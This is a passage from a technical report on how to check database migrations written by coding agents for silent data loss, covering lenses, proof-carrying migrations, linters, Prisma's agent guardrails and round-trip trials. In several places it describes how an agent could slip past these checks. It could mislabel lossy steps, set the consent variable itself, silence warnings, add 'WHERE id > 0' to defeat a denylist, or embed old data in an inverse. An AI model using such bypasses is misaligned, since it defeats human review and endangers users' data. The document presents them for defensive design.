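To update the source, `put` replaces the three visible rows with the edited view and leaves Galore unchanged. If someone changes the quantity of Paris to 5, both laws hold. If they change it to 2, the next `get` will leave Paris out, which breaks the second law, so the lens has to reject the edit. Someone could also add Galore to the view with a quantity of 5, and then the source would have two quantities for one album. Lenses therefore need information about dependencies such as album → quantity. Developers declare these dependencies in the system that *Incremental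 Relational Lenses* (2018) describes. Horn and colleagues add a type checker that tests whether a lens is well formed.

Even so, get can lose information. The view would be the same if the shop had two copies of Galore, and put restores the right number only because it also receives the old table. An agent could replace the table with the view, drop the original, and accurately describe the change as a lawful lens, but put would no longer have the old table it needs. So a reviewer who sees a lens has to ask where the old source will come from. InVerDa relies on its auxiliary tables for this, and takes its two round-trip conditions from symmetric lenses, a variant in which each side can hold data that the other lacks.

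### How much real history the operators covered

The main test case for these languages is MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. Its developers published 171 versions of the database schema between April 2003 and November 2007. Of the 170 steps between versions, 94 changed the tables or columns. Curino and colleagues described all of those changes with 269 uses of their operators. Adding, dropping and renaming columns made up 81% of the uses, and about 30% of all uses dropped a column or a table.

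Herrmann and colleagues rewrote the same history in BiDEL with 211 operators and reproduced the schema of every version exactly. Their script drops only 21 columns, compared with 71 in the earlier one, probably because PRISM has no operator for dividing a table by columns. A developer using PRISM has to copy the table and then drop the unwanted columns from each copy, while BiDEL's DECOMPOSE does this in one operation. If that is the reason, many of the 71 drops lost no information, and a checker that flagged every DROP COLUMN would have raised many false alarms.

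This covers changes to a schema's structure well, but silent loss often comes from other changes. In 22 of the 170 steps, the developers changed a column's data type. Curino and colleagues counted these steps separately, because applications can usually keep running the same queries afterwards. But narrowing a type removed the third decimal from the shop's balances, and neither language has an operator for it. An agent would have to add a converted column, drop the old one and rename the new one. This is clumsy, but InVerDa would then keep the old values.

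BiDEL can express six of the shop's eight changes. Rounding balances, merging plan codes, replacing NULLs, converting timestamps and joining names can each be written as adding a calculated column and dropping the old ones, and DECOMPOSE covers the split of the orders table. BiDEL can't express the merging of duplicate customers, because that adds up balances from different rows and its operators can't sum across rows. The UPDATE with the forgotten WHERE clause isn't a schema change, so InVerDa would treat it as an ordinary write and pass the wrong statuses on to every version.

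The MediaWiki studies can't show how common such cases are, because they covered the history of a schema and not statements that only changed data. They also covered only one project, written by people two decades ago. Some later researchers have avoided operators, partly because of the need for inverses. *Synthesizing Database Programs for Schema Refactoring* starts from an existing program and the old and new schemas, and searches for an equivalent program for the new schema.

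A team that adopted a restricted language would therefore need some way to allow other code. If it simply allowed raw SQL as an exception, the exceptions would include many of the changes most likely to lose data silently.

### Inverting and proving ordinary code

A tool can automatically work out the inverse of some ordinary programs. *Automatic Program Inversion Using Symbolic Transducers* (Qinheping Hu and Loris D'Antoni, 2017) presents Genic, which handles programs that read a list or string a few items at a time and write output as they go, such as encoders that turn binary files into plain text. Genic first checks whether the program is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. If it is, Genic searches separately for a formula to undo each step, then combines the formulas into a complete inverse. No algorithm can always decide injectivity even for this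 narrow kind of program, so Genic accepts only a restricted class. It inverted 13 of 14 real encoders and decoders. A checker could use something similar when an agent re-encodes a text column, but most migrations include operations that don't fit this model, such as joining tables.

A more general option is to have the agent write whatever code it likes and prove that the code is lossless. Lao and Trummer (2026), in *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V*, show that agents can now produce such proofs, though for storage code rather than migrations. In GenDB-V, agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 write database engines specialised for particular data and hardware. Part of each engine is a builder B, which takes a database D and lays it out in storage in whatever way the agent thinks will be fast. The agent also writes a definition, Rep(S, D), of what it means for storage S to represent database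 D. It must then prove two statements, the first for every database D that satisfies the schema's constraints, and the second for all S, D₁ and D₂:

Rep(B(D), D)
Rep(S, D₁) and Rep(S, D₂) together imply D₁ = D₂

Together these prove that B is injective. If B maps two valid databases to the same storage S, then S represents both of them, so the two databases are equal.

Both statements are needed to stop an agent from cheating with its own definition of Rep. If the agent defined Rep so that any storage represented any database, the first statement would be trivially true but the second would fail. If it defined Rep so that nothing represented anything, the second would be trivially true but the first would fail.

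The agent can't edit the two statements. A program called Verus checks the proofs using a constraint solver, and GenDB-V rejects any code that uses Verus's commands for skipping a proof step. The overseer doesn't have to trust the agent, but still has to trust Verus, the solver, the compiler and the formal description of SQL.

The agents completed proofs for all 28 query templates in two benchmarks, and for a general engine that accepts any supported query on one benchmark's schema. The proofs cover the queries' answers as well as the storage. The supported part of SQL includes filters, joins, subqueries, grouping, totals and sorting, and models NULLs, duplicate rows and runtime errors. It leaves out recursive queries and window functions, which calculate a value for each row from neighbouring rows.

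Lao and Trummer also examined engines from a rival system whose agents only had to pass tests. They found that these engines gave wrong answers on valid data for 16 of the 28 templates. One engine assumed that no order had more than 64 lines, and failed on an order with 70. A migration could contain the same kind of mistake, and a search of small databases would miss it.

Producing the 28 templates and their proofs cost about $2,310 in total. The median template in the larger benchmark took 5.4 hours, and specifications and proofs made up 77% of the code. A migration of a few lines should need much less, but Lao and Trummer didn't test any.

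The same two statements would work for a migration if we read B as the migration and S as the new database. The main gap is that the formal description of SQL covers queries but not statements that change data, such as UPDATE and ALTER TABLE. It also supports only whole numbers, exact decimals, dates, text and true-or-false values, so it can't yet describe the shop's time zone offsets or the conversion of order numbers to floating point.

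Requiring a proof also avoids some of the undecidability described in the previous section, because checking a finished proof is much easier than deciding whether a migration is lossless. An agent may fail to find a proof for a lossless migration, and no proof exists for a lossy one. In either case, the agent can add a complement and prove that the result and the complement together determine the original. For the merged plan codes, that proof has five cases, one for each old code.

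## What do migration tools check today?

Few developers write migrations in a language like BiDEL. Most write SQL or use a tool that generates it, and get their warnings from that tool or from a linter, a program that searches code for risky patterns. These checks depend mainly on the kind of statement. A dropped column nearly always triggers a warning, while an UPDATE usually doesn't, no matter how it changes the values. Many of the warnings are about statements that would lock a table for too long or break a running application, rather than about lost data.

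### Warnings about lost data

Prisma has the most explicit scheme. Version 8, which the company presented in July 2026, gives each step of a migration one of four labels, as Prisma's *How migrations work* explains:

| Label | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| additive | adds something new | adding a column |
| widening | changes the structure without losing rows or values | dropping a constraint |
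| destructive | can lose rows or values | dropping a column, or a type change that can change values |
| data | changes rows but not the structure | filling in missing names |

Prisma writes a migration with destructive steps only after the developer has confirmed each step, for example by stating that a column is to be deleted, renamed or converted. Steps with the other three labels need no confirmation.

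Microsoft's Entity Framework Core, whose manual recommends joining the two name columns, has a single yes-or-no flag for each operation that indicates whether it might lose data, according to Microsoft's *MigrationOperation.IsDestructiveChange Property*. The tool warns about such operations when it generates a migration. The warning is useful for renamed columns, because Entity Framework Core often can't distinguish a rename from a deletion and generates code that drops the old column and adds an empty one. Stanley's *Changing a SQL Server column type during EF migrations* describes the same warning for a column changed from text to integers. But the warning comes when the tool generates the file, so it doesn't cover SQL that a developer or an agent adds afterwards.

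Atlas, another migration tool, uses the word "destructive" more narrowly. The built-in checks under that heading in Atlas' *Migration Analyzers* cover only dropped schemas, tables and columns. Atlas reports type changes separately, because PostgreSQL may have to rewrite the whole table and block all access while it does so. An agent that narrowed the shop's balances from three decimals to two would therefore get the same warning about a slow operation that it would get for harmlessly widening the column.

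One of Atlas' rules does address a silent loss. MariaDB can keep every earlier version of a row, and turning this feature off deletes the history permanently but leaves all the current rows. Atlas points out that counting the rows wouldn't reveal the loss.

SqlPackage, Microsoft's deployment tool for SQL Server, has an option called BlockOnPossibleDataLoss, on by default, that stops a deployment if the schema changes could lose data. This includes loss through reduced precision, so it should catch the rounded balances. But it works by comparing schemas, so it would miss an UPDATE in a script that runs before or after the deployment, because an UPDATE doesn't change the schema.

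### Warnings about locks and downtime

Other linters aren't designed to detect data loss. Strong Migrations, a linter for the web framework Ruby on Rails, classifies an operation as dangerous if it blocks reads or writes for more than a few seconds or is likely to cause application errors. Squawk, a linter for PostgreSQL, is meant to prevent downtime and encourage good practice. It flags dropped tables, but the reason given in its rule list is that existing clients may depend on them. The same list recommends timestamps with a time zone, which still discard the customer's original UTC offset.

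pgfence, also for PostgreSQL, grades each statement by the lock it takes. According to Prisma's *pgfence*, dropping a table is a critical risk because it blocks all access to the table. Building an index in the ordinary way is a medium risk, although it loses no data. An UPDATE that marked every order as shipped would rank low on such a scale, because PostgreSQL lets other users keep reading the table and changing other rows while it runs.

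So these linters catch some losses by coincidence, because dropping a column or changing its type also tends to lock the table or break an application. pg-migration-lint's *Rule Reference* lists 52 rules, including separate groups for operations that lose data, for locks and similar hazards, and for statements that change existing rows.

Strong Migrations also flags any SQL that a developer executes directly. If the agent ran the UPDATE with no WHERE clause in a migration, the tool would flag it, but it would also flag the correction of "Tuirn" to "Turin".

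A developer or agent writing a migration can silence most of these warnings in the migration itself, by wrapping the step in a `safety_assured` block in Strong Migrations or adding a comment in Atlas. A team can configure Atlas to run a check despite the comment, which helps as long as the agent can't edit the configuration file.

### Down migrations restore columns, not contents

Suppose an agent drops the shop's phone column and supplies a way back:

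Up: `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone`

Down: `ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text`

| id | phone before Up | phone after Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NULL | NULL |
| 2 | '' | NULL |
| 3 | 555-0142 | NULL |
| 4 | 555-0199 | NULL |

The column has its old name and type again, so a test that compared only names and types would pass. But three of the four values are wrong, and the first is right only because it was already NULL.

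Many tools would classify this migration as reversible. Rails can automatically reverse a column drop if the developer specified the column's type. Django, a Python web framework, can do so if the column allows NULL or has a default value. Alembic, another Python tool, gives each migration upgrade and downgrade functions. Flyway runs an undo script that accompanies the original migration script. None of these tools checks whether the reversal restored the column's old contents.

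*MigrationOperation Class* describes an older version of Microsoft's tool in which each operation has one property for the operation that reverts it and another for whether it may lose data. Dropping a column can therefore have an inverse and still lose data.

Undoing an addition can lose data too. Reverting a migration that added a column deletes whatever users have stored in it since, and applying the migration again doesn't bring those values back (Atlas, 2024). Prisma 8 has no down migrations, so to undo a change, the developer plans another migration that leads back to the earlier schema. The example in Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery* removes a recently added column of display names. Prisma labels this step destructive and recommends copying the names elsewhere first if anyone still needs them. Prisma's verification command then passes whether or not anyone made a copy, because it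 compares the database with the schema.

Changes to existing values are harder to undo because the schema doesn't record them. Prisma's *Generating down migrations*, written for an earlier version of Prisma, warns that a down migration reverts the schema but not any changes that a script made to the data. If a migration replaced NULL phone numbers with empty strings and then banned NULLs, the generated down migration would allow NULLs again but leave the empty strings in place.

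Some tools check a rollback for data loss before it runs. According to Atlas' *Down Migrations*, Atlas plans the rollback from the current state of the database and, by default, checks that the plan won't delete data before running it. Teams can write their own down scripts for changes that Atlas can't infer. MigrationGuard, a linter for Entity Framework Core that appeared in July 2026 and still has very few users, warns if a Down migration would destroy data that the Up migration had filled in.

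In *Setting to confirm destructive/weird migrations*, the Django user awiebe proposed that Django warn about any column change that could lose data, unless the author has declared in the migration that a suitable data migration exists. This would catch careless drops. But an agent that merged the shop's two name columns would have copied both before dropping them, so it could make that declaration in good faith and still lose the information about where "Mary Ann" ends and "Lee" begins.

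### Staged changes

Atlas and Prisma recommend a pattern called expand-and-contract for changing columns that an application uses. The team adds a new column, has the application write to both columns, copies the old data across, and switches all reads to the new column. A later migration drops the old column once nothing uses it.

Prisma gives combining two fields into one as an example of when to use this pattern. In the shop, first_name and last_name would exist alongside full_name for a few weeks, during which the team could still recover from the mistake. The final migration would then lose the boundary between the names, just as a one-step migration would. Atlas advises checking before the final migration that no running version of the application refers to the old column, but this doesn't check whether the new column contains everything that was in the old one.

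pgroll, an open-source tool from the company Xata, automates staged changes in PostgreSQL. To change a column, the developer supplies one SQL expression that converts old values to new ones and another that converts new values to old ones. pgroll keeps both columns and both versions of the schema in use until someone completes the migration, and then drops the old column. This resembles InVerDa from the previous section, but pgroll doesn't prove that the two expressions undo each other. For the rounded balances, the second expression could simply copy the rounded value.

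Staging makes some silent losses visible to ordinary tools. Most tools don't flag `UPDATE customers SET plan = left(plan, 1)`, which replaces each plan code with its first letter. If the agent has to put the letters in a new column first, it can lose the original codes only by dropping the old column, which nearly every tool flags.

### Prisma's measures for agents

In August 2025, Prisma added a check aimed at coding agents. If Prisma detects that it was started by Claude Code, Cursor, Replit or another well-known agent, it blocks `prisma migrate reset`, the command that wipes the database, until the user explicitly consents (Burk, 2025, *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*).

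Sundarani (2026) writes in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database* that the error message tells the agent to stop, explain what it was about to do, and ask the user for consent. Once the user agrees, the agent passes the consent back in an environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start. An agent could set this variable without asking, so Sundarani recommends a written rule against it. The check also covers only Prisma's own commands, so an agent can still run DROP TABLE through another program.

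Madden argues that warnings don't work well on agents, partly because the error message often names the option that bypasses the warning. Prisma 8 therefore has no reset command. It also records in each database its schema version, and a migration runs only if it starts from that version. This should prevent many accidents in which an agent connects to the wrong database.

Prisma's command for updating a development database directly stops if the update would destroy data. Prisma lists the operations in the current plan, and the agent can override the stop only for those operations. For ordinary migrations, the agent has to confirm destructive steps when it plans the migration, which it can do itself with a command-line option. The command that later applies the migration doesn't require confirmation again, so a human reviewer has to check the labels after the migration is planned and before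 it is applied.

Prisma 8 also checks the database before and after most steps. It runs the "after" check first and skips the step if that passes, since the change must already be there. Otherwise it runs the "before" check, makes the change and repeats the "after" check. When adding a phone column, for instance, it first confirms that no such column exists, and afterwards that it exists with the right type.

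### Would Prisma 8 flag the merged plan codes?

For a step that changes data, the developer writes a query that finds rows still in need of the change. Madden and Datta (2026), in *Data Migrations in Prisma 8*, explain that this query provides both the "before" and the "after" check. For the merged plan codes, it could look for codes longer than one character:

| Stage | What Prisma does | Result in the shop |
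|---|---|---|
| Before | looks for a plan code longer than one character | finds one, so there is work to do |
| Change | shortens every code to its first letter | B2, A1, B1, A2 become B, A, B, A |
| After | looks again for a longer code | finds none, so the step passes |

The migration passes both checks and is labeled "data", so the agent doesn't have to confirm anything and the reviewer gets no warning about data loss. Setting every customer's plan to "A" would pass the same checks, because they test only whether the old codes are gone. That is true after any merge, however much information it loses.

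Prisma would label an UPDATE "data" whether or not it loses information. In one example from Prisma's *Editing a migration*, a developer adds a display name column and fills it with "Anonymous" wherever it is NULL. This loses nothing, because the column is new and every value in it is NULL. If the column had been an optional field for years, the same UPDATE would make users who had never entered a name look the same as any who had chosen to be called "Anonymous".

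In another example, the developer replaces a true-or-false column, isAdmin, with a role column. True becomes "admin", false becomes "member", and the migration drops isAdmin. Prisma labels the drop destructive. But isAdmin can't be NULL, so anyone could rebuild it exactly from the roles.

The labels are also easy to get wrong, because Prisma requires the developer or agent who writes a step in raw SQL to choose its label. An agent could label a lossy UPDATE, or even a step that drops a table, as additive.

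Madden describes a separate safeguard for queries that an application runs through Prisma. It can reject an UPDATE without a WHERE clause, so it would block the statement that overwrote the order statuses if the agent sent it through Prisma. Adding `WHERE id > 0` should get past this check, as with the denylist that Kaya and colleagues tested.

### The eight changes, tool by tool

The table shows which of the shop's eight changes should trigger a warning in each of five tools, assuming each change is part of a PostgreSQL migration. The entries are untested predictions based on the tools' documentation. A question mark means the documentation doesn't settle the case.

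| Change | Prisma 8 | Entity Framework Core | Atlas | Strong Migrations | MigrationGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten statuses | no | no | none listed | direct SQL | data change? |
| Rounded balances | data loss | data loss? | table rewrite | type change | table rewrite |
| Merged plan codes | no | no | none listed | direct SQL | data change? |
| NULLs replaced by empty strings | no | no | none listed | direct SQL | data change? |
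| Lost time zone offsets | data loss | data loss? | table rewrite | type change | table rewrite |
| Joined names | data loss | data loss | data loss | dropped column | dropped column |
| Merged duplicate customers | no | no | none listed | direct SQL | data change? |
| Split orders table | data loss | data loss | data loss | dropped column | dropped column |

Prisma, Entity Framework Core and Atlas probably flag the same four changes, which drop a column or change its type. The other four only change or delete rows, and these tools have no standard warning for them. Atlas offers paying customers more than a hundred further checks, some of which may help. Teams can also write their own Atlas rules, but these match the text of a statement, so they have the same weaknesses as a denylist.

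MigrationGuard has a rule for UPDATE and DELETE statements in a migration. The question marks are there because the rule's sample message mentions data changes mixed with schema changes, so the rule may not cover a migration containing only an UPDATE. Even if it does, it only gives a warning, and only errors make the build fail. MigrationGuard also reports any raw SQL it couldn't analyse, which is like the "undetermined" verdict of a sound checker, but the report doesn't stop the migration.

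When a tool correctly warns of data loss, it still hasn't identified what the migration loses. It would give the same warnings about the split orders table and the joined names even if constraints made both changes lossless.

Some tools recommend a lossy change. If a migration bans NULLs in a column that may contain some, Atlas warns that the migration could fail and suggests replacing the NULLs first. Its example sets them to 0. In a column of stock counts, this would make uncounted products look the same as sold-out ones.

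### How close do the tools come to a formal test?

None of these tools documents a test for injectivity, lossless joins or determinacy, but a few of Atlas' rules amount to special cases. Atlas correctly doesn't count dropping a virtual column as destructive, because the database computes such a column from other data. It also doesn't warn about some lossless type changes that leave the stored values unchanged, such as allowing longer text. But leaving values unchanged is a stricter condition than keeping different values different, so Atlas still reports a change from 32-bit to 64-bit integers, even though it loses no information.

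Atlas' advice on dropping columns comes closer to the formal definition. It suggests running this check first, where `c` is a column of table `t`:

`SELECT NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM t WHERE c IS NOT NULL)`

The migration runs only if every value in the column is NULL. Adding an empty column back would then restore the original exactly. So the migration is lossless on every database that passes the check, provided nobody writes to the column between the check and the drop.

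Teams can write such checks for other changes too, as Atlas' *Safeguarding Migrations with Pre-Execution Checks* describes. Three of the shop's migrations would be safe under these conditions:

| Change | Condition to check first | Result in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Round the balances | every balance equals its rounded value | fails, because of 10.004 and 25.119 |
| Split the orders table | no product has more than one depot | fails, because of the lamps |
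| Merge the plan codes | every code is A1 or B1 | fails, because of A2 and B2 |

The second condition is the functional dependency product → depot, so by Heath's theorem the join would restore any table that passed. This assumes we treat NULLs like other values, as in the section on lossless joins.

For the plan codes, the condition has to name specific codes. Checking only that no two customers have different codes with the same letter is not enough. A shop whose B customers are all on B1 would pass that check, and so would one whose B customers are all on B2. The two shops would look the same after the merge, so they are a witness pair and the migration is still lossy.

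Atlas only runs the conditions that people write, and doesn't check whether those conditions rule out a loss. In one of Atlas's examples, a migration drops a table of roles if the table is empty or if no user has a role. The second condition protects the record of who has which role, but the migration would still delete the names and descriptions of any unused roles.

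## What can a trial run on a copy of the data show?

A team can also run a migration on a copy of the database, try to undo it there, and see whether the original data comes back. Unlike Atlas's pre-execution checks, this doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right condition to test. A trial covers only the data in the copy, so it shows less than a proof would, but it is enough if the migration will run once, on that data.

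### The round trip

The test needs the migration T and a proposed inverse R, such as a Down file:

1. Copy the database D.
2. Run T on the copy, which gives T(D).
3. Run R on the result, which gives R(T(D)).
4. Compare R(T(D)) with D row by row, counting duplicates and treating NULL like any other value.

If the two are equal, the shop can get today's data back by running R, even if nobody can prove anything about the migration in general. No program can decide whether `DELETE FROM b WHERE EXISTS (...)` is lossless for every query that could go inside the parentheses, but the trial only runs one query once, on one database. If that query returns no rows, the statement deletes nothing and the trial passes.

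A rule that can lose information will still pass the trial if it loses none on the data being tested. Rounding to whole cents, for example, passes when every balance is already in whole cents. Afterwards, the record of the trial is the only evidence that nothing was lost, so the team should keep that record and the inverse that passed.

A failed trial is harder to interpret, because either T or R could be at fault. Running T once more, on the restored data D', helps to tell which. If T(D') = T(D), then D and D' are two different databases with the same result. They are a witness pair, and T is lossy, provided D' satisfies the constraints. If T(D') differs from T(D), then R is wrong, because it returned a database that could not have produced the result. Here is one example of each:

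| Stage | Replace NULL phones with '' | Raise an order total by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | NULL (Mary Ann), '' (Omar) | 1,000 |
| After the migration | '', '' | 1,100 |
| After the proposed inverse | NULL, NULL | 990 |
| After the migration again | '', '' | 1,089 |
| Conclusion | the migration is lossy | the inverse is wrong |

In the second example, the agent tried to undo a 10% rise with a 10% cut instead of dividing by 1.1.

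### When the inverse contains the data

After the update with the forgotten WHERE clause, all four orders have the status "shipped". This script undoes the damage perfectly:

`UPDATE orders SET status = CASE id WHEN 101 THEN 'paid' WHEN 102 THEN 'packed' WHEN 103 THEN 'shipped' ELSE 'cancelled' END`

The round trip passes only because the script now contains the only copy of the old statuses. An inverse can also pass in less obvious ways, by reading a backup table or connecting to the original database. The trial should therefore run R somewhere that contains only the migrated data.

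A checker can find values written into the script by shuffling the statuses in a second copy and repeating the round trip on it. The script above would fail because it would restore the old order of statuses. A short inverse that turns every plan B into B1 would also fail, even in a shop where that is correct today. An inverse that fails on the shuffled copy can still be useful, but it depends on facts about today's data that would be lost with the script.

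Such an inverse is a complement written as code, so the team has to treat it as data, keep it out of the agent's reach, and include it when handling erasure requests. If a Down file contains customers' names and is stored in the source code repository, deleting a customer's row leaves that customer's name in the repository's history.

### What a round trip doesn't measure

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used round trips to measure silent damage by language models. Their benchmark has 310 sets of documents from 52 professional fields. Each editing task has one instruction to make a change and another to reverse it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back into one chronological ledger in a new session with no memory of the first. After ten round trips, the best three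 models of April 2026 had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, and all 19 models averaged about half.

A SQL migration should do better than this, because a database applies the same rule to every row, while a model that rewrites a document can make a mistake anywhere. According to the paper, a round trip can also miss failures, since a model that returns the document unchanged gets a perfect score. A migration that did nothing would get one too, so a separate test has to confirm that the migration made the intended change.

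Two errors can also cancel out. Laban and colleagues consider this unlikely for their models, which make random mistakes in separate sessions. It seems more likely when one agent writes both scripts from the same misunderstanding. Suppose its first script swaps customers' first and last names, and its inverse swaps them back. The round trip rightly passes because no information is lost, but the shop will address customers by their last names until someone runs the inverse.

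The benchmark leaves out edits that can't be reversed, but it includes many that can be reversed using a saved note. For example, if a task reorders the sections of a document, the model must also save the original order in a separate file. Storing the digits of the shop's merged plan codes works the same way.

The comparison at the end of a trial run has to be exact. When Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rate how similar two documents were, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the true scores on the harder cases. Models used as judges tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the originals. For tables, a program can compare every value, so there is no reason to use a model.

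### Cheaper signals

The easiest signal to get is that the migration ran without an error, but this is very weak evidence that it worked. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an agent that translated database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The paper reports that about 78% of the "ok" verdicts proved nothing, because PostgreSQL accepts a function's body without checking that the things it refers to exist.

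Teams often compare summary figures from before and after a migration. Each of these misses some lossy changes:

| What the check compares | Lossy change it misses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rows per table | every order marked "shipped" | four rows before and after |
| Distinct values per column | balances rounded to cents | four different balances before and after |
| A checksum per column | plan codes sorted and handed out again by row position | the column still contains the same codes |
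| Whether each old value still exists | the desk order's depot changed from Lyon to Turin by a rule for all desks | order 101 still has Lyon |

A checksum is a number computed from the data that usually changes when the data does. SQL Server's function for whole columns ignores the order of the rows, according to Microsoft's *CHECKSUM_AGG (Transact-SQL)*, so it can't detect that customers have exchanged plans. The checksum also has a small chance of staying the same when a value changes. Another function computes a checksum for each row, but Microsoft's *BINARY_CHECKSUM (Transact-SQL)* warns that it gives "McCavity" and "Mccavity" the same result on a server that ignores case. On such a server, it could miss a migration that put every surname in lower case.

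The separated emails and discount codes defeat all four checks at once, because each column is still intact.

Comparing checksums of the original and migrated data also raises false alarms, since a harmless 10% price rise changes the checksums. They work much better at the end of a round trip, where the two sides should be identical. A program can compute a cryptographic hash of each complete row, including its key, and compare the hashes instead of moving whole tables between servers.

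A stricter count tracks each value separately. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes agents that load scientific tables into relational databases. Every value must end up either in the new database or in a quarantine table with a reason, and the two counts must add up to the number of values in the source. They did for all 45.1 million values in four datasets, including 18 that were spreadsheet error messages. In one test with planted errors, the researchers left a sample ID blank, and the system quarantined the 184 values in that row. This kind of count keeps values from disappearing unnoticed, but a rounded balance would still count as loaded.

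Some tools compare complete rows. Amazon's Database Migration Service, which copies data from one database to another, can check each source row against its counterpart in the target. This check is off by default, according to AWS's *Data validation task settings*, and it works only for tables with a primary key or unique index. For other tables, AWS suggests comparing row counts or checksums by hand, which has the gaps shown in the table above.

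### Start from the old data

A comparison covers only what its writer chooses to compare, so an agent that forgot a column in the migration can forget it in the comparison too. Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic (2026) ran into this problem in *AptMQL-Bench* when they converted 21 relational databases from BIRD to MongoDB, a system that stores nested documents instead of tables. BIRD is a public benchmark for turning questions into SQL.

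They first tried an existing mechanical method, which nests each row inside the row that its foreign key refers to. It failed completely on six databases. Three contained a table that refers to itself, which sent the program into an endless loop, and the other three produced documents too large for MongoDB. On seven others, it finished but silently dropped rows whose parent row was missing, as an inner join would. The losses ranged from 0.007% to 25.87% of all rows. The smallest was about three rows out of 42,500, so even a check that allowed a difference of 0.01% would have missed it.

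Copying every table unchanged lost nothing, but queries on eleven of the databases then took at least 40 times as long as on a design made for MongoDB. So Nguyen and colleagues had coding agents create such designs, with a person reviewing each stage. The agents listed every field in the new database and the column it came from, then wrote a migration script and a validation script. The validation script ran paired queries on the old and new databases and checked that the answers were identical.

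The validation script caught many mistakes. When a collection had many fields, the agent often left a few behind because of a mismatched type, an unexpected value or an overlooked column. But the script took its list of fields from the agent's own design, so it could only find differences between the design and the new database. Suppose an agent redesigns the shop's customers table and lists six of its seven columns, forgetting the phone numbers. The migration copies those six columns, and the validation script compares the same six and finds no differences. Running the script more often or on more data wouldn't help, because none of its queries check the phone column. The agents also sometimes left out a whole table because they judged its contents obsolete.

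Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a pass that starts from the source. A fixed script goes through every column of the old database, guesses where its values went, and flags each value that has no match. The agent sorts the flags into intended changes, such as a converted type, and genuine losses. A person then reviews the losses and has the agent repair the design and run everything again. In the end, all 21 databases migrated without losing a row.

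The sorting step is a weak point, because the reviewer never sees what the agent classifies as intended. If an agent left out a table because it thought the data was obsolete, it may well classify the omission as intended for the same reason when the script flags it. The pass also matches values column by column, so it could miss a lost pairing between values in different columns. The project had some protection against that, since it also included translations of the benchmark's 3,186 SQL queries, each of which had to return the same result as the original.

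The human reviewer spent an average of about 27 minutes per database on design and validation, and between 13 and 42 minutes on each of the eleven databases with recorded times. The pass from the source took about six of the 27 minutes. These are the reviewer's own estimates, and they reflect years of experience with both kinds of database. A live company database with undocumented columns would probably take longer.

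### Constraints can get lost too

A round trip can test the schema as well as the rows. In *A Model-Driven Approach to Database Migration with a Unified Data Model*, Ortín, Hoyos and García-Molina (2026) converted three relational schemas, without any data, to document schemas and back, and compared the results with the originals.

The round trip restored every table, and every primary and foreign key if we count a key as preserved when it still does the same job, but it lost other details. In one schema, from the TPC-C benchmark for order processing, it failed to rebuild 14 of the 92 columns and added 10 new ones, mostly because the document schema had replaced keys made of several columns with single identifiers. A timestamp type with a time zone came back as a more general type. In another schema, all additional uniqueness rules disappeared because the document schema had no place to record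 them.

In a separate test with real rows, Ortín and colleagues ran nine queries on the old databases and their migrated versions. All nine gave equivalent results, so comparing query results would not have revealed the missing rules. A missing uniqueness rule doesn't change existing rows, but it allows new rows with duplicate values. A later migration could then lose information, for example by merging customers who have the same email address.

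### Branches instead of full copies

Copying a large database for every trial is slow and takes a lot of storage. Several systems now offer branches, which are writable copies that share unchanged data with the original. Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, starts a branch at a point in the log of changes and records later changes to the branch and the original separately. Dolt stores tables in a tree similar to the one the version-control system Git uses for files, so creating a branch takes little more than adding a pointer.

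Agents already use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents on Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) says an agent typically creates a branch, tries a change, runs some queries, and then discards the branch or builds on it. In *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database that runs in a web browser, an agent can merge or drop a whole branch, including any schema changes.

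*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of branching on five kinds of agent work, and none completed all five within two hours. Neon took about 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch, but Dolt's reads became between 5 and 4,000 times slower than Neon's as the number of branches and changes increased. Some of these workloads needed hundreds of branches, though, while a migration trial needs only one or two.

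Only Dolt fully supported listing the differences between two branches and merging them. On Neon, a checker has to read both branches and compare them itself. Branches save little space when a migration rewrites every row, because few unchanged pages remain to share. In a workload that added columns and filled them in, Neon used about 4 GB of extra storage and Dolt 93 MB, although Ang and colleagues caution that the figures for Neon are rough.

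A branch makes a trial easy, but somebody still has to choose the test. In one of their examples, an agent adds a loyalty tier for customers, merges the branch in which the application's tests pass, and deletes the others. Tests for a new feature rarely check whether old data has been lost. Somebody has to compare the branch with the original before the merge, while both versions exist.

### Size, privacy and later data

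For a very large database, a team may want to test a sample, but a sample can easily miss rare problems. Suppose ten of a million customers have a space in their first name. A random 1% sample misses all ten about 90% of the time, and the joined names then pass the round trip. Sampling each table separately also breaks the links between tables. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cut databases down for a benchmark by first keeping the rows that certain queries needed, then the rows linked to those by keys. A team can use a sample to find failures quickly, but only a trial on all the rows can show that today's data is recoverable.

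A full copy contains everyone's personal data and is often less well protected than the live database. Masking the data first can hide the problem, because replacing "Mary Ann" with "Customer1" removes the space that causes it. The trial is safer if it runs next to the live database, under an account that the agent doesn't control, and returns only the verdict and the number of rows that differ. It also needs to be cut off from outside services, or a migration script that sends emails will send them to real customers.

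The live database keeps changing during the trial. AWS says its row comparison can't validate rows that change continuously, and it reports that one team using it on live data saw about 100 false mismatches a day. Comparing two versions of one fixed snapshot avoids these mismatches, but the trial then doesn't cover an order that arrives an hour later. A migration can also produce different results in the trial and the real run. If it keeps one of two conflicting rows without specifying which, the trial might keep the row with Oslo and the real run might keep the row with Riga.

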